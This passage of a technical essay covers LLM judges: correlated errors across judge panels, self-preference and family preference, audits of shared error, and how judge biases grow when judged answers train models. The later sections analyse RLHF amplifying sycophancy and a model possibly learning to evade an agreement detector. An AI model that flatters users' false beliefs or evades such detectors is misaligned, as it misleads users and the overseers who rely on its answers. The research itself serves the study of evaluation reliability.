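For a panel of nine, lowering the correlation from 0.391 to 0.2 helps more than adding any number of equally correlated judges. The formula also works for votes if a wrong vote counts as an error of 1 and a right vote as 0.

### Nine judges worth two

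The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families on three sets of language-inference problems. In MNLI and SNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, it was to choose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each set had 1,000 items, with 100 human labels per item, and the most common label served as the reference.

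On MNLI, the main dataset, all nine judges were right on 29.0% of items and all nine were wrong on 5.1%. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on less than 0.1% of items. Even when all nine judges gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli also simulated judges that voted independently but had the same error patterns as the real ones. The table compares their accuracy with the real panel's, and includes a fourth test in which the judges compared pairs of answers from RewardBench:

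| Dataset | Effective judges | Best single judge | Panel | Independent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On the three language-inference sets, the panel fell 8 to 22 points short of the independent prediction.

Judges may make the same mistakes because some items are hard for everyone. To account for this, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, and measured each judge's error pattern separately in each group before simulating the votes. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten groups. But items that are easy for people and that models tend to get wrong stay in an easy group, where the errors they cause are counted as dependence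 between judges. The gap therefore includes some difficulty that is specific to models. This affects how the errors are explained, but not whether the panel gets the item wrong.

Some of the errors are also debatable. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges, so ambiguity can't be the main cause of the shared errors.

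Language-inference tests are an imperfect guide to how judges choose answers, because the judge classifies one item at a time instead of comparing candidates. The judges also shared a tendency to answer "contradiction" too often, which has no direct equivalent when comparing answers. The RewardBench test is closer to selection, and the judges' errors were even more correlated there, at 0.44. The loss of accuracy was smaller, at 6.8 points, because the judges were usually right. Correlated errors therefore seem to carry over to selection, but the 22-point loss on MNLI shouldn't be expected elsewhere. None of these tests required the panel to pick a winner from a large pool.

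Weighting the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. The best stable result came from Dawid and Skene's method, which infers each judge's error rates from the votes and closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI. Kohli's headline figure of at most 11% excludes a weighting based on the correlations. That weighting closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

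By the figures in the table, giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. This is also a weighting scheme, so Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. Identifying the best judge requires reference labels, but so does weighting by accuracy, one of Kohli's stable methods.

### Evidence in favour of panels

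Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They pooled the verdicts of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) and compared the result with GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more than GPT-4 did, at about a seventh of the cost. On Natural Questions, for example, the panel's agreement was 0.763 and GPT-4's was 0.627, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

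Most of that advantage came from the choice of models rather than from pooling them. On Natural Questions, each small model beat GPT-4 by itself, and Haiku alone scored 0.749. GPT-4's score there also rose to 0.725 with an instruction not to overthink. On HotpotQA, Haiku beat the panel, 0.873 to 0.867. Still, the panel came first or second in every comparison, which helps a developer who doesn't know in advance which judge will do best.

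Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (July 2026) found a clearer benefit in *SynthAVE*, a study of product labelling. Judges read a product description and decided whether it supported a stated attribute, such as a silver finish, contradicted it, or did neither. The study used seven models with three prompts each, for 21 judge configurations. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent judges. The majority vote was still right on 95.2% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration.

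However, the reference labels are biased towards the panel. The process that wrote the descriptions also assigned each a label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without review when the panel's majority matched it, as happened for 88.9% of the products. An expert who checked 400 of these cases overturned 3.0%. After adjustment for how often the judges were unanimous, about 2.1% of all products would have a wrong label that counts as a success for the panel. Correcting for this lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93.1%. The best single judge would catch up only if it had been right on about three-quarters of these products, which is unlikely given how often the judges erred together. The panel's lead is probably real but smaller than three points.

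### How both findings can hold

Kohli's panel of about two effective judges barely matched its best member on MNLI, while Scarinci and colleagues' panel of 2.6 effective judges beat its best member by three points. These results are consistent because the effective number describes how much averaging reduces variance, and a panel with an effective number of two can still be better than a single judge.

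A panel beats its best judge when voting improves on the average judge by more than the best judge does. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time. Voting added 4.5 points, but the best judge was 4.3 points above average, so the panel was barely more accurate than that judge. In the product study, the average judge was right 88.0% of the time. Voting added 7.2 points, and the best judge was only 4.1 points above average. In both panels, the judges' errors were still far from independent. If 21 independent judges were each right 88% of the time, their majority would be wrong on fewer than one product in 100,000.

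The effective number doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be, either. Consider two panels of three judges, in which every judge is wrong on 20% of items:

- In the first panel, all three judges are wrong on the same 20%. The correlation is 1, the effective number is 1, and the majority is wrong on 20% of items.
- In the second panel, exactly two judges are wrong on 30% of items, with each pair failing together on 10%. The correlation is only 0.375 and the effective number is 1.7, but the majority is wrong on 30% of items.

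Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, produced a similar effect with ten real judges. They kept the judges' votes on 2,000 pairs of answers fixed and reversed some of the reference labels, choosing pairs where the most position-biased judges already supported the worse answer. With a fifth of the labels reversed, the measured correlation between votes had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared to be worth 6.0 independent judges instead of 3.4. Yet verdicts with at least three-quarters of the votes were right only 79% of the time, compared with 90% when a twentieth of the labels were reversed. The test was artificial and doesn't establish how often such failures occur naturally, but it does mean that developers should measure a panel's accuracy directly instead of inferring it from a low correlation.

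### Choosing the members

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's study, the average correlation between two models from the same family was only 0.047 higher than between two from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Scarinci and colleagues found a larger difference, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, but they defined a family as the same model with different prompts. Panels of three models with one prompt were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for panels of one model with three prompts.

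More accurate judges can be more alike in their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. A mixed panel of six frontier models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.83. The small models made different mistakes but many more of them, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges.

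Replacing a few strong judges may work better than adding many weak ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated Kohli's measurement on the same three tasks with 32 models and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective judges. They then took the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. In all eight cases, which included a fourth dataset of online comments, some replacement made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. These replacements swapped models that ranked in the top six individually for models that ranked 15th or lower. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so part of the small gain in accuracy may be luck.

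Different kinds of models can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge saved money, but even with the ideal threshold, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

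### What disagreement cannot reveal

A developer without reference labels might hope to spot a panel's mistakes by looking for disagreement. Afrin and Shihab show why this fails for shared errors. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an independent part u of its own. For k judges:

Var(average error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (k − 1)/k

Here disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. The shared part moves every score equally, so it changes the mean but not the disagreement. If a panel of five judges has a Var(c) of 0.9 and a Var(u) of 0.1, the variance of its average error is 0.92 and its disagreement is 0.08. A second panel of five with the two values swapped has an error variance of 0.28 and a disagreement of 0.72, so it is far more reliable even though it disagrees nine times as much.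 Differences in leniency between judges also add to the disagreement without affecting which candidate wins.

Too little disagreement among judges can be a sign that they share errors. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 20 independent judges, each right 90% of the time, would have at least two votes on each side in 61% of cases. A panel may also split much less often than this because its questions are easy. A single unanimous verdict doesn't show whether the panel is right.

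More elaborate statistics can't solve the problem. Let q(A) be candidate A's quality, b_j judge j's offset for the prompt and e_j(A) its error on A. Take any quantity h(A) that averages zero over the candidates, and move it from error to quality, so that q′ = q + h and e′_j = e_j − h for every judge. Then:

q′(A) + b_j + e′_j(A) = q(A) + h(A) + b_j + e_j(A) − h(A)

= q(A) + b_j + e_j(A) = judge j's score for A

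A panel's scores alone cannot show whether the judges share a bias or are scoring accurately, because both can produce the same scores. If every judge gives long answers an extra point, for instance, the scores are the same as if the judges were unbiased and long answers were a point better. Dawid and Skene's method can estimate accuracy without labels only because it assumes that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed, which judges with a shared bias would not do.

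### Searching more candidates with a panel

A panel's average score is subject to the same winner's curse as a single judge's. Let v be the variance of the average error, and suppose large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. If the panel passes over the best candidate for a worse one, the winner's error must exceed the best candidate's error by at least the difference in quality. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors in the pool. With K candidates, Afrin and Shihab show that each of those extremes is at most √(2v × ln K) from zero on average, which gives:

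expected loss ≤ 2 × √(2v × ln K)

The bound grows with the square root of ln K, so going from 4 candidates to 256 only doubles it. A panel lowers the bound by reducing v, but correlation between the judges' errors limits the reduction. With r at 0.391, nine judges choosing among about 20 candidates have the same bound as one judge choosing among four. An unlimited number of such judges would reach that bound at about 35 candidates.

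The actual loss is often well below the bound. In the earlier example where quality and error had equal variances, a single judge choosing from four candidates lost 0.30 standard deviations of quality on average, while the bound was 3.3. The bound also depends on the assumption about large errors. If every judge overrates a rare kind of worthless answer, v has to be much larger than the ordinary variance for the bound to hold.

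Afrin and Shihab also tested panels on selecting answers. Five reward models scored 32 answers, written by a very small model, to each of 120 school maths problems from GSM8K. Perfect selection would have given a correct answer to 37% of the problems. Picking the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer to 10.0%, and using only the judge that had done best on separate data gave 7.5%, a difference within the margin of error. The panel did 2.8 percentage points better than the single judges did on average, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

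### An audit with two outside measures

Scores alone can't reveal a shared error, so an audit needs an outside measure of quality, or *anchor*. Human ratings or a stronger judge could serve as the anchor, but either will have errors too. If the anchor's score for an answer is too low, every judge appears to overrate that answer, and the anchor's error looks like one shared by the panel. When the anchor's errors are independent of the panel's, this increases the estimated variance of the panel's average error by the variance of the anchor's error.

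Afrin and Shihab remove this inflation by using two anchors. Let e be the panel's average error, and η₁ and η₂ the errors of the anchors. Subtracting each anchor from the panel's score leaves e − η₁ and e − η₂, apart from offsets, and their covariance is:

Cov(e − η₁, e − η₂) = Var(e) − Cov(e, η₂) − Cov(η₁, e) + Cov(η₁, η₂)

If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's, the last three terms are zero and Var(e) remains.

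The auditor draws two candidates for each of many prompts and compares the panel's score gap between them with each anchor's. Suppose the panel scores candidate A 3 points above candidate B, the first anchor scores it 1 point above, and the second 2 points above. The panel's gap is then 2 points larger than the first anchor's and 1 point larger than the second's. Half the product of these differences is 1, and the average of such values over many prompts estimates Var(e). Using two candidates from the same prompt cancels any offset common to both scores.

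The independence assumption is hard to satisfy where the audit would be most useful. If both anchors favour long answers and the panel doesn't, Cov(η₁, η₂) is positive and the audit overstates the panel's error. If the panel and both anchors favour long answers equally, the bias cancels out and the audit misses it completely. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. But a perfectly accurate checker would make the second anchor unnecessary, because subtracting true quality from the panel's scores leaves only the panel's error. No such checker exists for open-ended writing. Afrin and Shihab also compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on the maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

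The audit also needs a lot of data to give a firm guarantee. On GSM8K, with exact answer checking as one anchor and 80 pairs of candidates, the typical estimate of the panel's error variance was 0.017, but the safety margin for sampling error was about 0.61. The resulting limit on the loss was no better than the limit set by the scoring scale. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

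## Judges that share errors with the models they judge

A judge can share mistakes with the generator as well as with other judges. Many systems make this likely by using the same model for both jobs, or two models from one developer. Three separate problems can follow:

- *Self-preference*: the judge rates its own outputs above equally good outputs from other models.
- *Family preference*: the judge does the same for outputs from similar models, such as others from its developer.
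- *Shared error*: the judge accepts a mistake that it would also have made, whoever wrote it.

### How each problem can occur alone

Self-preference can arise from a name alone. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models paired positive words with their own names and companies more than with competitors'. When the experimenters gave a model a false identity, its preferences followed that identity. Such a judge could favour an answer labelled as its own even if it shared no errors with the model that wrote it. If the answers carry no names, the judge has to recognise its own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* showed that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could do this better than chance, and that self-preference rose with this ability.

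A judge can prefer answers from related models because their text is more predictable to it. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and related models tend to assign high probabilities to each other's writing. If a judge gives higher scores to predictable text, it will prefer a related model's answer over an unrelated model's, even when both are correct and the judge wrote neither.

A judge can accept a wrong answer because it makes the same error, without favouring its own outputs. A comment on the forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* explains that judging an answer implicitly means answering the question again and comparing the results. If the judge arrives at the same wrong answer, it marks the candidate as correct, even if a person wrote it.

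### Why shared error matters most for selection

In best-of-n, one model usually writes all the candidates, so a judge that adds a point to everything that model writes doesn't change their ranking. An error the judge shares with the model can change the ranking, because it raises the scores of only the candidates that contain the mistake.

Suppose a question contains a misleading detail that causes the generator to answer incorrectly 60% of the time. The judge always makes the same error, so it scores these incorrect answers above the correct ones. A single random answer is correct 40% of the time, but best-of-n selection with eight independent candidates returns a correct answer only if all eight are correct, which happens less than once in a thousand tries.

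Self-preference and family preference matter more when the pool mixes several models' answers, or when the judge ranks the models themselves. Familiarity can also affect which answer the judge selects from a single model's pool, since some answers are more predictable to the judge than others.

### Separating favouritism from quality

The obvious test for whether a judge favours its own answers compares the scores it gives them with those it gives other models' answers. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that this mixes bias with quality, because a strong model's answers may deserve higher scores. They use separate "gold" judgements to estimate quality.

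Another solution is to keep the answers fixed and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open models, using two sizes from each so that no judge saw its own outputs. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other judges gave the same answers 54.4%, so Qwen's bias was 7.6 percentage points. Yi's bias was also 7.6 points (49.7% against 42.1%), Gemma's was 8.4 and Llama's was 3.4. A simpler test that didn't compare judges on the same answers made Qwen look heavily biased, by 16 points, and Yi look unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

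Adjusting for human judgements of quality barely changed the judge's preference for answers from its own model family, although the annotators often disagreed. Familiarity explained more of it. The judge assigned about twice as much probability to each piece of a same-family answer as to each piece of other answers, and adjusting for probability reduced the family effect by 61%. This correlation doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

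The same comparison gives a similar result in medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. Seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers when the prompt gave no marking criteria, so the criteria weren't the main cause.

Some apparent self-preference is shared error. When a question is too hard for a judge, the judge may prefer its own wrong answer to another model's correct one because it can't tell which is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore compared how often judges chose their own wrong answers with how often they chose other models' wrong answers. In that comparison, only 51% of the original findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*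 (Guey and Bougault, 2026) also reports little favouritism when four models revised text to meet instructions that a program could check.

### Newer judges compared with human votes

Arena (2026), the company that runs Chatbot Arena, compared newer judges with people's votes on the same pairs of answers. Twelve models judged 1,460 pairs, and Arena reported in September that they chose their own responses 70% more often than people did. For example, if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the model would choose them 68% of the time. Most of the judges also favoured models from their own family.

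In November, Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, published a study whose hypotheses and analysis they had registered in advance. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems, in both orders. A win counted as 100 points, a tie as 50 and a loss as 0. The table shows how far each judge's average score for a developer's systems was above or below the human voters':

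| Judge | Anthropic systems | Google systems | OpenAI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite each favoured their own developer's systems relative to the average for other developers, including two not shown here. Haiku did the opposite, and Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI.

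Subtracting the human score removes quality differences that voters noticed, but it doesn't isolate favouritism. Flash-Lite's preference for Google is hardly larger than that of Haiku, a competitor's model. Both judges ranked the systems much as the voters did, and voters placed Google's and OpenAI's systems first and Anthropic's last. A judge that agrees with voters but is more consistent than any one of them will produce more lopsided win rates, so it will seem to favour whichever systems voters prefer.

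The evidence of favouritism is stronger for Opus and Sonnet, because their rankings differed from the voters' ranking. They placed Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine systems, while voters placed it seventh. Yet Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured Anthropic's systems even more. The Claude answers may have had strengths that voters overlooked, such as greater accuracy. Han and Kim say they can't tell from their data whether the judges or the voters were right, and Arena's comparison with voters has the same limit.

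### A measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often because both are usually right, so plain agreement is a poor measure of shared error. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For multiple-choice questions, observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models each give the correct option a 60% probability on average, and every question has four options, their chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4²/3 = 41.3%. If their observed agreement is 60%, their similarity is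 (0.6 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413), or 0.32. A similarity of zero means that the models agree only as often as independent models would.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions. The judges marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the solution. The scores a judge gave correlated with its similarity to the models it was judging, at 0.84 on average. Some of that correlation reflects accuracy, since a capable judge resembles capable models. With the accuracy of the judged models held constant, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions.

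Goel and colleagues call a judge's preference for models similar to itself *affinity bias*, by analogy with recruiters who favour people like themselves. Shared errors explain the preference at least as well as favouritism does. A judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept wrong answers that it believes are right, and models similar to the judge give more of those answers.

They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Harder questions accounted for little of the rise. Faulty answer keys could account for some of it, because two strong models that both give the true answer will be marked as making the same mistake. As models improve, such cases make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

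### How often models agree when both are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where every question had three wrong options, the rate averaged 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it averaged 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

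Higher accuracy and a shared developer both raised agreement, but which mattered more depended on the dataset. On Helm, raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation from the average added about 13.5 percentage points, and sharing a developer added 2.2. On the Hugging Face data, the same rise in accuracy added about 5 points, sharing a developer added 6.6, and sharing an architecture added 7.6.

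Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when a judge uses its own answers as the answer key. The judge credits a model for every answer they share, including wrong ones, and gives no credit for correct answers that the judge missed:

overstatement = P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the model on 60%, and both are wrong on 15%. The model is then right on 5% of questions that the judge gets wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge wrongly accepts 9% of all answers and wrongly rejects 5%, so it reports an accuracy of 64%. If their wrong answers matched only at the chance rate of one third, the two errors would cancel. If the judge and the model swap roles, the judge still reports 64%, but the true accuracy is 80%.

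In Kim and colleagues' Helm results, every judge overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. For selection, this means that a judge that only re-answers the question can't recognise a correct candidate when its own answer is wrong. Real judges also read the candidate's reasoning, which Kim and colleagues' test leaves out, and may find an error there that they would have made when answering from scratch.

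### When two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the contributions of accuracy and similarity. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that two models accept a false claim, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The probability that both accept it is:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

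If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, they will both accept 0.5% of false claims when their errors are independent. The weaker model then disagrees with 90% of the stronger model's mistakes, which exposes them. If the weaker model shares every error of the stronger one, the overlap reaches its maximum of 5% and the weaker model exposes none of those mistakes, even though each model is as accurate as before.

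The next table applies the formula to three pairs of error rates, with the two average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured across families and within them using one of their methods:

| Error rates | Independent | ρ = 0.26 (across families) | ρ = 0.36 (within families) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| 10% and 5% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| 1% and 1% | 0.01% | 0.27% | 0.37% |

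When both models have error rates of 20%, using a judge from another family removes about a sixth of the false agreement, while halving both error rates would remove more than half. When both models are very accurate, nearly all the remaining false agreement comes from correlation between their errors.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on five datasets. They read each model's verdict both from its output and with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With mass-mean probes, pairing models across families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

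Part of the reason is that two families had only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, false agreement still fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes, but stayed at 8.4% with logistic probes. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer learns much more by testing a particular pair than by knowing whether the models are related.

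Probes had fewer false agreements than outputs. When both accepted the same share of claims, the rate was about 9% for mass-mean probes and 13% for outputs. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors.

### Checking complementary claims

Gorbett and colleagues also give a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The auditor asks each model about two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims has accepted the false one, so two models that do this share an error.

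Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, they also both accept the true claim. The check shows that both models accepted at least 6% of the false claims, while the actual rate is 10%. The check doesn't assume that the models err independently.

In the other four pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a *shared flip*. Two correct models would give the same verdicts if the other claim were true, so a shared flip can't be detected from the verdicts alone. The check therefore gives a minimum for shared error but no useful maximum. A low result doesn't show that shared error is low, particularly for models trained to answer consistently, because nearly all their errors will be flips.

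How much the check finds depends on how the models fail. Many of the outputs were biased towards "yes", which produces contradictions that the check can find. After Gorbett and colleagues removed that bias, the check found 30–78% of the outputs' false agreements, depending on the dataset, and 5–77% of the probes' false agreements. The check also needs properly formed pairs of claims. If both claims in a pair are true, two correct models will accept both and the check will report an error that doesn't exist.

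The swap test for position bias, which shows a judge the same two candidates in both orders, works in much the same way when one candidate is better. It can detect a shared error if two judges both pick the first slot in both orders, but not if both prefer the same wrong answer, because their choice stays the same when the order changes.

### Another family or the most accurate judge

Developers often hear that a judge should come from a different model family than the generator. They also hear that they should use the most accurate judge available. These recommendations conflict when the most accurate judge comes from the same family as the generator.

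Most of the evidence favours choosing a judge for its accuracy over choosing one from a different model family. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, changing families reduced false agreement by about one percentage point at best. In Kohli's panel, error correlations were only slightly higher within families than across them. Guan and Du's tournaments improved accuracy even though their judges mostly came from the generator's family. Ordinary truth probes were also better at finding shared errors than a classifier trained specifically to find false agreements. Among claims that two models had both accepted, the probes ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 90% of the time, compared with 82% for the classifier.

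In Han and Kim's results, Haiku and Flash-Lite, judges from different developers, each reached the same conclusion as human voters on 22 of 23 pairs of systems. Both got the same pair wrong, so comparing them did not reveal the error. Luna reached a conclusion on 14 pairs, but only seven were right. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna raised that to seven out of eight, but left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. Haiku helped by revealing that Luna was a poor judge. Luna may have done badly because its reasoning was turned off.

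A judge from the same model family as the generator might also be better at noticing problems in its outputs. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, cites evidence that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can, but warns that a related judge could share the generator's blind spots. In Garg's tests on stories, judges favoured their own family only slightly, and being related didn't help them recognise the character of the model that wrote the story.

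A developer can avoid much of this argument by measuring how often each judge accepts wrong answers from the specific generator being judged. That rate reflects both the judge's accuracy and the errors it shares with the generator. Suppose 30% of the generator's answers are correct and two pass/fail judges each accept 90% of those. The related judge looks better on a benchmark of many models' answers, where it accepts 15% of wrong answers and the unrelated judge accepts 20%. But on this generator's wrong answers, the related judge accepts 30% and the unrelated judge still accepts 20%. By the formula for pass/fail judges, the system's accuracy is at most 56% with the related judge and 66% with the unrelated one.

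About 400 labelled wrong answers would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. Without such labels, the more accurate judge is the better default. If two judges are similarly accurate, it is sensible to choose the one from a different family than the models being judged. The judge's family matters more when the pool contains answers from several developers, because a preference for one developer's answers no longer applies equally to every answer.

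## Using selected answers to train or improve models

When a system selects an answer for one user, a mistake by the judge affects only that answer. If a developer then trains the generator on the selected answers, or uses the judge's scores as a reward, the mistake can affect every later answer. The new generator writes more of the kinds of answers the judge favours, so the next pool contains more of them even before the judge selects from it. Some systems also retrain the judge on the results, which can correct its mistakes or reinforce them.

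### How a small bias grows

The judge in the opening section's constructed example preferred correct answers 75% of the time and long ones 60% of the time, other things being equal. Suppose its scores now become a reward. In a standard model of such training, each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(β × reward) and then rescaled, where β is the strength of training. With β = 1, one round triples the odds that an answer is correct and multiplies the odds that it is long by 1.5. If each round starts from the previous round's generator and uses the same judge, the results are:

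| Rounds | Correct | Long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 96% | 77% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Accuracy rises faster at first but soon has little room left to improve, while length keeps growing. The last seven rounds add 21 points to length but less than 4 to accuracy. If the developer restarted from the original generator each round, accuracy would stay at 75% and length at 60%.

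Outside information can enter this loop at several steps. People can write the prompts, other models can contribute candidates, a program can check answers in place of the judge, human labels can retrain the judge, and a separate test can determine whether to keep the new generator. New prompts alone don't correct the judge, because the judge still decides which answers to reward.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) gives an example in which information enters through the labels. A small model wrote its own tasks, and a program interpreter supplied the correct answers. The original model had solved none of 889 test items. Three separate runs solved 31 to 38 of them after one generation of training, 49 to 63 after two, and 59 to 83 after three.

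### When training makes a model more sycophantic

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. It often increases when developers train a model on human preferences, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which this happens, using the same model of training as above. For one prompt, let p be the share of the original model's responses that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β × reward) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the average over the others. Then:

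change in the share that agree = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Agreement grows exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. When training is weak, this happens if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. When training is strong, the highest rewards matter most, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can be enough. Best-of-n follows the same rule, with the quantile weights described earlier in place of the exponentials. If the model almost never agrees with the user to begin with, agreement grows little because p(1 − p) is close to zero.

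The reward can acquire this tilt from the people who compared the responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the tilt depends on the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, and this average can favour the response that loses most comparisons. Suppose they prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time on 90% of such pairs, but only 1% of the time on the other 10%. The agreeing response wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward favours correction.

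To measure how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

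The 30–40% figure describes responses written on instruction, and a model's natural responses could give a different figure. Whether sycophancy rises overall also depends on how large the tilt is on each prompt. In the one before-and-after comparison, the model was more sycophantic after RLHF.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief:

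penalty = max(0, ln(m₁/m₀) / β)

Suppose 30% of responses agree, every agreeing response gets a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one, and β is 2. Training without the penalty raises agreement to 54%. A penalty of 0.5 cancels the advantage and keeps agreement at 30%. This changes the result of training less than any other way to stop sycophancy from rising. But it doesn't remove sycophancy that the model already had, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the model might learn to evade during training. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

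### One round of training on selected data

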